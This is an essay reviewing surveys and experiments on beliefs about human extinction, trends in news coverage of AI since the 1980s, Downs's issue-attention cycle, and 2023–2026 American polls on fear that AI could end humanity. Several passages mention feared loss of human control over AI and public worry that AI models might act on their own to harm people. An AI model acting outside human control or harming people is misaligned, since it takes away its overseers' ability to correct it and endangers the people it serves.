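Early research suggested that many people expected humanity to die out eventually, but few expected it soon. *Beliefs about human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) reported a web survey of almost 600 people, 45% of whom believed that humans would become extinct. Many of them thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, and others put it 5,000 years or more away. People who were more inclined to think about the future were more likely to expect extinction, so thinking ahead more often would not necessarily make the public more hopeful.

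A survey from early 2013 found much more alarm about the near future. For *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) questioned 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They found that 54% thought there was at least an even chance that "our existing way of life will end" within 100 years, and 24% (30% in the United States and 19% in Britain) thought there was at least an even chance that humans would be "wiped out".

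The answer scale probably pushed these numbers up. It ran from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted each point as ten percentage points. Someone who thought the risk of extinction was 2% had to pick either "almost no chance" or a point that counted as 10%.

People may also not have been estimating a risk at all. Eckersley (2015) cautioned that their answers probably expressed "a more general uncertainty and fear". An anxious person may give a high number to any bad outcome, and the survey data fit this interpretation. People who gave extinction a higher chance worried more about global issues (a correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but the correlation with worry about their own health, money and relationships was almost as strong (0.23).

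More recent surveys let people name any percentage. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans (in July 2022 and March 2024) and Chinese people (in February 2023) how likely humans were to go extinct within about a century. The median answer was 5% in both American samples and 15% in the Chinese one, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance. The American averages were higher than the medians, at 20% and 15%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

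The American median was the same in 2022 and 2024, even though ChatGPT came out in between and warnings about AI were widely reported. The samples were small (185 and 251 people), so the surveys could have missed a modest change. In a third American sample, from March 2023, the median was 12%. The question in that survey gave nuclear war, asteroids, advanced AI and engineered pandemics as examples, which may have made extinction easier to imagine.

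Coleman and colleagues note that a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk produced a median estimate of 6%, close to the American public's 5%. In another part of the study, 15 minutes of training in how to weigh risks lowered the median from 12% to 5%. Most people therefore probably had no settled estimate, and the similarity between the public's figure and the experts' does not show that the public had worked out the risk.

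### What people do with gloomy expectations

Randle and Eckersley also measured how people responded to the thought of a threatened future. The most popular statement, with 78% agreeing, was that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life". This is easy to agree with because it does not mention what people would have to give up. Fewer people (48%) agreed that the future looked grim, so they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they love, and 36% agreed that the world faced a final conflict between good and evil.

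People who gave human extinction at least an even chance were about as likely as everyone else to support the statement about transforming the world (77% compared with 78%). They were more likely to favour focusing on themselves and their loved ones (60% compared with 44%) and to see a final conflict between good and evil (58% compared with 29%). Only persuading people that humanity is doomed might therefore produce more resignation than action, although a single survey cannot show which belief came first.

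The kind of end people expect also matters. Matthew Billet and colleagues at the University of British Columbia developed a questionnaire on beliefs about the end of the world. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, it covers how soon people think the end will come, whether humans or a divine power will cause it, how much control they have over it and whether it will be good or bad. A Christian who looks forward to Jesus's return and an engineer who fears a nuclear war might both tell a pollster that the end is near, but only the engineer has a reason to want it stopped.

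### Whether extinction seems worse than other disasters

In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, between 66% and 70% of respondents thought human extinction would be bad, 21% to 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad, and under 10% thought it would be good. A harder question is whether people think extinction would be especially bad for reasons beyond the number of deaths.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) based an experiment on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying.

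In a population of eight billion, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only these deaths should find the step from 0% to 80% four times as bad as the step from 80% to 100%. But survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent every future life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives, over a million times the number of people alive now. Someone who gives these lives similar weight to present ones should find the step from 80% to 100% far worse. Parfit did, and predicted that most people would disagree.

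He was right about most people. Among Britons who gave the expected ranking, only 23% judged the step to extinction to be the greater difference. The researchers had randomly assigned other participants to altered versions, to find out why:

- In one version the victims were zebras, because people might feel less strongly about the individual deaths.
- In another the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody.
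- A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would have no future after extinction.
- The last described a very long future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would reach unless it went extinct.

The table shows the share of people who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater difference. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States.

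| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| No more children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good long future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the American one for the version about children. The reminder's effect is the most telling, because a few sentences about the long term roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, without changing the catastrophes themselves. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on immediate suffering and tend to overlook the future unless someone brings it up.

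People who gave an unexpected ranking never answered the main question, and their number varied between versions, which could distort the comparison slightly. Even with these people counted, the share of the British sample who found extinction uniquely bad rises from 19% in the original version to 39% with the reminder and 67% with the very good future.

A more serious worry is that the reminder makes it fairly obvious what participants are meant to consider, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The description of the good future also changed more than one thing, since it included the information that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which was not in the original version.

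The majority's first answer is not a mistake either. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering it would cause, and that nobody suffers from never being born. They can still care a great deal about preventing extinction, since it would kill everyone alive. The experiment is evidence that the distant future plays a small part in people's first reaction, not that people are indifferent to the end of humanity.

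In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that the better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (a correlation of 0.51). The Americans who told Pew they expected decline may therefore have had less reason to mind extinction, if they really believed what they said. A film or news story that makes the future look miserable could then raise fear of disaster while making survival seem less worth the effort, although neither study tested this.

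People who already work on existential risk answered differently. The researchers recruited 71 people who considered reducing it the most important cause, and 86% of those who answered the main question in its original version found extinction uniquely bad. Advocates who talk about the loss of humanity's whole future may therefore be appealing to a point that seems obvious to them but has not occurred to most of their audience.

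### How much priority people give it

When researchers ask about extinction on its own, people give preventing it very high priority. In the July 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. The median respondent wanted to spend 11% of global income on it. That is more than the American federal government spends in total, so it seems unlikely that respondents had considered the cost.

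Reducing the risk of extinction fared much worse when people had to rank it against other issues. In March 2024, another group of Americans ranked eight issues, and it came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. Both results are compatible with real concern about extinction.

In 2022, the median American said the chance of human extinction this century would have to be 30% for preventing it to become the top priority, six times the median estimate of the actual risk. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower this threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They first asked half of the participants how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. Extinction would kill far more people, so it should have a lower threshold. Considering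 the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants then chose between extinction and issues such as health care and education, the two halves did not differ in their priorities.

In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues taught people to multiply the chance of an event by the size of its consequences. By that method, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives on average, so it is better than saving one life for certain. People did not give preventing extinction a higher priority after this training either. They may have strong views about priorities that do not depend on such calculations, or they may think helping people who are suffering now comes first.

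Results on this measure also varied between experiments. Both used the same scale, from −3 (strongly favouring the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly favouring work on extinction), but untreated participants averaged +0.5 in the first experiment and −0.7 in the second, two months later. Those in the first had just read a scenario in which a risk would certainly kill everyone in the world if it came about, which may have been enough to shift their answers toward work on extinction.

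### Whether distance makes the future abstract

Construal level theory, from psychology, offers a general explanation for why people might agree that a distant danger matters and then do little about it. According to the theory, the further something is from a person's direct experience, the more abstractly they think about it. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) applies this to distance in time and space, to people unlike oneself, and to events that may never happen. For example, a person might think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before, think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

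Extinction in 2100 would be remote in almost all these ways, so the theory seems to fit it well. People would think of it as a big idea with no practical steps, and would set it aside while they dealt with immediate concerns such as rent.

The evidence for the theory is much weaker than it first looked. In a well-known 1998 experiment, 32 people imagined doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year and chose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" (concrete) or "securing the house" (abstract). Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, a large difference of 0.92 standard deviations.

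Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment with 2,941 people, as part of a project with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. The difference shrank to 0.08. If we picked one person from each group at random, the person imagining next year would be the more abstract thinker about 74% of the time based on the original result, but about 52% based on the new one, where chance alone would give 50%. The project's tests of the other kinds of distance did not support the theory either.

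Other researchers randomly selected 20 published experiments on the theory and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate, according to SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a summary for a conference on improving psychological research. Someone could still argue that the theory holds for the distant future, since Calderon and colleagues compared tomorrow with next year and mostly tested students. Decades might have an effect that a year does not, but that would be a new claim and would need its own evidence.

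McGonigal offers a related explanation based on brain scans. A region that is active when people think about themselves becomes less active when they imagine themselves far in the future, and she concludes that people treat their future selves as strangers they do not care about. However, she also reports that this region becomes less active when people think about others. Since most people care very much about their friends and children, lower activity there cannot simply mean less care.

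People who believe the danger of extinction is real may not think about it every week simply because they believe that only governments can do much about it. Coleman and colleagues asked how much various groups could reduce the risk if they wanted to, on a scale from 1 to 7. Americans gave governments an average of 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0.

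## The rise and fall of news coverage of AI

Researchers can use the archives of daily newspapers to track attention to AI year by year from the 1980s onward, including the years before and after the releases of the film *A.I.* and ChatGPT. Surveys about the distant future are harder to use this way because they are conducted years apart and seldom repeat a question.

### How researchers measure coverage

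Searching news articles for "AI" also finds many that are not mainly about it. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles from January 2022 to September 2024. Some were about Air India, and many others mentioned AI only in passing. They then had a language model name each article's three main topics and kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of them. Counting every match would have made the coverage look more than five times as large.

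A narrow search term, by contrast, misses relevant articles. A search for "generative AI" leaves out articles that use only the word "chatbot", and the phrase could go out of fashion while journalists keep writing about the same systems.

A few journalists can have a large effect on article counts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study by Nguyen and Hekman of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them. If he had covered another subject, the total might have been about 6% lower with no change in public interest.

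The next choice is whether to count AI articles or measure their share of all articles. Suppose a newspaper publishes 50,000 articles one year, 250 of them about AI, and 80,000 the following year, 320 of them about AI. The number of AI articles has risen by 28%, but their share has fallen from 0.5% to 0.4%.

Something similar has happened to news about AI going wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks press reports of AI incidents, such as students using AI to cheat in exams. According to its monitor's website, these incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The amount of coverage is a better guide to how often readers come across such incidents, while the share is more useful for judging whether AI news as a whole has become more alarming.

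Tone is harder to measure than volume. Researchers can use software, pay crowd workers to rate articles online, or read the articles themselves, which is slow. Simple programs count positive and negative words, so they may classify "AI spots deadly cancers early" as negative. Language models rate such sentences more accurately, but their ratings can change with the wording of the instructions. Piper and Pearman therefore used two models and eight versions of the instructions.

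### Thirty years of The New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined more than three million articles that The New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They searched for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and found just over 8,000. Three crowd workers, paid $0.15 a task, read each paragraph.

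The workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for its relevance to AI and its optimism about AI's future. They also marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or the loss of human control. Fast and Horvitz dropped paragraphs with an average relevance of 3 or less, grouped the rest by article, and calculated AI articles as a share of all articles each year. They called an article optimistic if its average optimism rating was above 3 and pessimistic if it was below.

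The workers nearly always agreed on whether a paragraph was about AI (97%), but less often on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic (70%).

The share of articles about AI fell in the late 1980s, during an AI winter, a period when funding and interest declined after high expectations were not met. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Many of these systems were expensive to maintain, and in 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed. Articles about AI's lack of progress peaked in 1988, and AI's share of the newspaper's coverage reached its lowest point in 1995.

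The share then rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but note that the rise followed advances in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. It also followed a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers discussed whether their work needed limits. Horvitz had helped organise the meeting, so he had more reason than most to notice the story. Deep learning seems the more likely explanation, because it kept producing new things to write about, and one article could hardly have kept coverage growing for seven years.

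Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period, but the subjects changed a good deal. In the late 1980s the newspaper's keywords linked AI with space weapons, in the late 1990s with chess, and between 2010 and 2015 with driverless vehicles, start-ups and "doomsday". Hopes for healthcare and education became more common. Predictions that AI would make work easier became rarer, while predictions that it would take jobs increased sharply.

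The share of AI articles that expressed worry about losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the study. The number of AI articles also rose, so readers in 2015 would have come across this worry far more often than the tripling alone suggests.

The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers ticked the box. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, 81% of the ticked paragraphs expressed that concern. At that rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. If mistakes were equally common throughout the period, they would not create a rising trend and would tend to make a real one look smaller.

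The definition of concern about loss of control is a more awkward problem. Fast and Horvitz illustrated it with Skynet from the *Terminator* films and with *Ex Machina*, so an article about a film in which robots rebel could have counted as worry about AI. They also found that articles about AI in fiction had become more common, so some of the increase in concern may reflect film releases.

The paper's title refers to public perception, but a newspaper archive is an indirect way to study it. Fast and Horvitz partly addressed this by training a program to recognise worry about loss of control and running it on posts that mentioned artificial intelligence on Reddit, a large discussion site. The worry also rose there between 2010 and 2015, so the trend was not peculiar to one newspaper's editors. However, people who discussed AI on Reddit were hardly typical of the public, and some of them were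 probably discussing articles from the Times.

The archive also provides little evidence about earlier years. It has only short summaries of articles from before 1986, and just 40 of those from 1956 to 1986 mention AI, the first in 1977. AI had already gone through one winter in the mid-1970s, when the British and American governments cut funding, but the Times had so little coverage of AI at the time that it could hardly decline.

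### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

Coverage kept growing after 2016. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Brantner and Saurwein which found that about 40% of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from 2018. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage declined after 2018 in the American and British outlets they examined. Someone writing in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that the press was losing interest.

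ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the release and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The paper's opening summary reports a tenfold increase, but the second average is about 6.4 times the first.

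Even the smaller figure may be too high. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months. They also counted AI articles rather than measuring their share of all news. But these problems seem unlikely to account for most of a sixfold rise.

A longer count from the European Union, published in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), found 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream outlets worldwide between January 2022 and July 2025. Outlets published fewer than 1,000 a month throughout 2022 and twelve times as many by June 2023. By March 2025 the number had nearly halved, though the paper does not give the month used for comparison.

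The totals give some idea of how far coverage fell. At most 12,000 of the articles came from 2022, so the remaining 31 months averaged more than 9,000 each. Even half that average would be over four times the monthly level of 2022. Coverage may also have fallen less than it appears to have if journalists started writing "AI" instead of "generative AI".

Two studies found that the tone of AI coverage became darker after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label the situations that sentences describe, such as someone giving a warning. Warnings became three times as common among the labelled situations, and the share of articles with any language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31%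 and 67.5%.

Much of this increase came from mentions of particular harms, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of these sentences that mentioned vague or very general threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of those may have been about human extinction, but phrases like "the dangers of AI" are too vague to tell.

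*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo that found more negative headlines after ChatGPT's release.

Studies disagree about how negative the coverage is. A summary from the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, describes research by Anita Gohdes and colleagues in which 46% of articles about generative AI were negative. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues put the figure below 30% and found that positive articles were the largest group throughout. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. These studies used different outlets and rated tone in different ways, so changes over time within a single study are more informative than differences between studies.

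North American news about AI is more negative than AI news elsewhere, but so is North American news in general. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other three regions. North American articles mainly about something else were even more likely to be negative, at 41%. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for the difference in tone.

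Perhaps little of the coverage is about the distant future. *Disappointment or hype?*, a 2026 study of three leading American dailies, found that journalists were mostly cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Their articles were more positive when only the people who made or sold an AI tool discussed it.

Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues also examined 4,813 articles from sources that fact-checkers consider unreliable. They list the idea that AI might lead to human extinction among the alarming claims from these sources. But the heads of leading AI companies have given the same warning, so a study that treats talk of extinction as a sign of sensationalism may misjudge the coverage.

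All these studies measure what editors print, which can differ a great deal from what readers think. An article that a million people read counts the same as one that nobody opened. Readers' reactions may also differ from an article's tone. For example, a cheerful report about software that reads X-rays may leave a radiologist worried about work.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Coverage of AI has risen and fallen several times, and there is a well-known theory about why public attention does this. The American economist Anthony Downs set it out in 1972 in an essay about environmentalism, "Up and Down with Ecology", which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length. He thought that attention to most big domestic problems in the United States went through five stages:

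1. **Before the public notices.** The problem exists, and some experts or campaigners are already alarmed, but few other people pay attention. Conditions are often worse at this stage than later.
2. **Alarm and enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, make the public suddenly aware of the problem. People are also confident that society can solve it fairly quickly.
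3. **Realising the cost.** People gradually discover that a solution would be expensive and require sacrifices, often because the problem comes from something that benefits millions of them. Cars cause smog, for example, but people want to drive.
4. **Declining interest.** Some people become discouraged, others avoid the subject because it makes them feel threatened, and others get bored. By this time another problem has usually reached the second stage.
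5. **After the peak.** The problem receives less attention, with occasional revivals. But any agencies and programmes created during the second stage usually survive, so it still gets more attention and effort than before the public discovered it.

Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. Those that did usually had three features to some degree: only a minority suffered badly from the problem, the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it was not, or was no longer, exciting in itself.

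Downs relied on impressions rather than data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested part of the theory by recording 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In most policy areas, this activity had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. In the five areas where they compared activity before and after its peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. This supports Downs's fifth stage, but it concerns government agencies, which are much harder to end than news coverage.

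### Whether AI has followed the cycle

The table lists some of the best-known public warnings about advanced AI since 2000.

| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argues in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity |
| July 2009 | The New York Times reports on its front page that AI researchers have discussed limits on their own work |
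| October–December 2014 | The entrepreneur Elon Musk calls AI perhaps our biggest existential threat, and the physicist Stephen Hawking says it could end the human race |
| January 2015 | Researchers sign an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for work on keeping AI safe and beneficial |
| March 2023 | Another letter from the institute calls for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model |
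| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google and speaks publicly about the dangers, and the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support |
| 2026 | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and other prominent researchers warn that AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible loss of control |

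News coverage of AI rose in the boom of the 1980s and fell in the winter that followed, as in Downs's cycle, but for different reasons. The press was mainly excited about a promising technology, and it lost interest because the technology disappointed, not because people decided that controlling AI would cost too much. This is closer to the "hype cycle" of the consulting firm Gartner, in which people expect too much of a new technology and then too little.

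Fast and Horvitz date the sharp rise in coverage to late 2009, so neither Joy's essay nor Spielberg's film seems to have started one. The essay should have been a good candidate for the second stage, since Joy was a respected engineer, he warned that humans could become an endangered species, and the film came out 15 months later. Nanotechnology and DNA were among the subjects the Times most associated with AI between 2000 and 2004. Joy may have contributed to that, but scientists were giving journalists plenty of other reasons to write about both.

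One likely reason is that nothing happened to make the danger vivid. AI in 2001 could not hold a conversation, and from that September terrorism dominated American news. In Downs's terms, AI stayed in the first stage, when a few experts were alarmed but the public was paying attention to other things. This also weakens Tim Race's claim that *A.I.* suffered because people were weary of technology, at least with regard to AI itself, since they had seen little recent news about it.

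Coverage had already been rising for five years when the warnings of 2014 and 2015 came. The warnings probably contributed to the growing worry about loss of control in the Times, and "doomsday" appears among the paper's AI keywords for the period. Attention kept growing until about 2018, helped by events such as the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over a leading Go player. Nguyen and Hekman found a decline after 2018, which was too late to be a simple reaction to the warnings.

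The events of 2023 fit the cycle best. ChatGPT gave millions of people their first conversation with a capable AI system, and within six months Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies were warning of catastrophe. Governments responded with some of the confidence that Downs described. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models.

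The third stage followed in 2024 and 2025, at least among politicians, who worried more about falling behind other countries. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety, calling such rules a barrier to innovation. By March, news coverage of generative AI had nearly halved. The British institute survived, although the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, much as Downs and then Peters and Hogwood would have predicted.

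But coverage stayed well above its level before ChatGPT, and two of Downs's three conditions help explain why. He expected interest in a problem to fade partly because most people do not suffer from it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and many wonder what it will do to their jobs, so it can stay in the news even if most people do not suffer from it. He also thought the public would lose interest only if the problem was dull or became dull. AI companies keep releasing new models, and each release gives editors a new story.

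The remaining condition, that powerful groups benefit from the cause of the problem, fits AI very well. Slowing AI development would cost investors a great deal of money and delay products that many people want. If Downs was right, public interest in restricting AI should fade as people learn what they would have to give up, even if they remain fascinated by AI itself.

Attention to the danger could therefore rise and fall while attention to AI stays high. A count of all AI articles would not show this, because it would combine warnings about extinction with reviews of new phones. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) comes closer to providing the data needed to test this. It divides reports of actual and potential harm into 14 themes and finds that some have grown as a share of coverage, some have come and gone, and others have declined. More coverage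 of child safety, for instance, can leave less space for cyberattacks and faked images.

Most of the warnings in the table also differ from the events Downs had in mind, because they are statements by experts about something that has not happened. Neri and Cozman, as summarised by Brauner and colleagues, argue that such statements can make the public more aware of existential risk without an incident. Attention that depends on statements may fade sooner than attention to a disaster, since a newspaper can report the same prediction only so many times. It can also revive easily when someone more prominent makes the prediction or an AI system does something that makes it more believable.

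Downs's theory predicts that the warnings of 2026 will produce a burst of alarmed coverage, which will decline as people consider what a slowdown would involve. The count by Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues ended a year too early to include that coverage. The most useful test would be whether the share of all news devoted to severe dangers from AI has fallen back to its early 2026 level by late 2027. If it has, Downs's theory will have described attention to AI risk well, even if newspapers are publishing more about AI than ever.

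## Polls on fear of advanced AI

News archives show what editors printed about the dangers of AI. Pollsters can measure whether the public became more afraid only by asking the same question repeatedly, and few have done so. Our World in Data, a research website, notes that most surveys about AI measure opinion at a single point in time, which makes changes hard to follow.

One exception is a question from the polling company YouGov. Since April 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

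### Concern since 2023

The table shows the share of Americans who said they were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The first figure comes from 20,810 adults whom YouGov polled soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The second comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the low point, YouGov (2025) gives both figures for 2025, and YouGov (2026) gives the latest. With samples of around 1,000, a change of two or three points could easily be chance, but a fall of ten points followed by a rise of nine is too large to be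 explained that way.

Attitudes to AI in general followed a similar course. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The low point in YouGov's series also came when news coverage of generative AI had slumped, but a single match like this is weak evidence that either decline caused the other.

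The total was almost the same in April 2023 and April 2026, but concern fell among younger adults and rose among older ones. In a second YouGov poll from April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Three years later the figures were 43% and 44%. The 2026 poll included only a few hundred people in each age group, so neither number is exact, but the 30-point gap had disappeared.

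### Why liberals became more worried

Liberals have become more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By 2026, YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them would add only about five points to the national total.

The gap between the parties was much smaller that spring. In YouGov's poll of 31 March to 2 April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a difference that could be due to chance. A few weeks earlier, YouGov had asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, and the figures were 46% for Democrats and 37% for Republicans. Either much of the gap opened over the summer of 2026, or it mainly separates committed liberals from everyone else, including moderate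 Democrats. An October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, also found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI. That is consistent with the gap having opened recently, although the study combined 16 different worries.

One likely cause is the change of president. Donald Trump has made AI an economic priority and dismissed warnings about extinction. Republicans may have taken their lead from him, and Democrats may have come to distrust a technology that he promotes. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports surveys in which, between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Pew found a similar pattern with health care in 2010, when each party's expectations for 2050 depended on its opinion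 of a new law.

This explanation works better for liberals than for conservatives. If conservatives were simply following Trump, their concern about extinction should have fallen, but it hardly changed. Perhaps his reassurance cancelled out the effect of worrying news, but nobody has tested this.

Another possible explanation is that liberals and conservatives have different experience of AI. In a March 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that people who called themselves very liberal were more likely than the very conservative to have tried AI (71% to 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% to 28%). In 2023, however, concern about extinction was more common among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often (63%) than among those who never did (37%), so low use may not explain liberals' fear. Low use may also be a result of liberals' attitude, if they stopped using AI because they disliked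 it.

The size of the political gap also depends heavily on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18–21 September. In late May, however, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. Republicans seem about as uneasy as Democrats about where AI is going, but much less willing to call it a grave danger.

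### The polls of September 2026

Several national polls appeared in the second half of September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the warnings that preceded them, including a researcher's angry resignation from Anthropic and the company head's call for slower development.

In the first poll, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Another 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. According to Landymore, 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent.

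CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about AI in science but worried about its effect on jobs, and pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September found that 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The poll found that 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

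Those numbers are much higher than YouGov's from the spring, and even further above the 27% of voters who told The Argument that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The table shows the four side by side.

| Poll | Date (2026) | What people had to judge | Answers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May – 3 June | How likely AI is to make humanity extinct | Likely | 27% |
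| YouGov | 31 March – 2 April | How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 45% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | How much risk there is that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

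The questions in the table set very different standards, so the table does not by itself show that alarm rose from spring to autumn. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would not call it likely, so The Argument's poll would leave her out. She could reasonably call it a moderate risk in Politico's poll, and she might well be very concerned, because 10% is a high chance for so bad an outcome.

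Quinnipiac's wording is also easier to agree with than YouGov's, which is about AI causing the end of the human race. Something can threaten human survival without ending it, as nuclear weapons have since the Cold War, and the words "could potentially" weaken the claim further.

Part of the gap comes from people who have no opinion. YouGov lets respondents choose "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% gave no answer in Quinnipiac's poll. Leaving out these respondents raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54% (45 ÷ 83) and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 74%, which shrinks the gap from 28 points to 20. The rest must come from differences in wording, timing and interviewing method.

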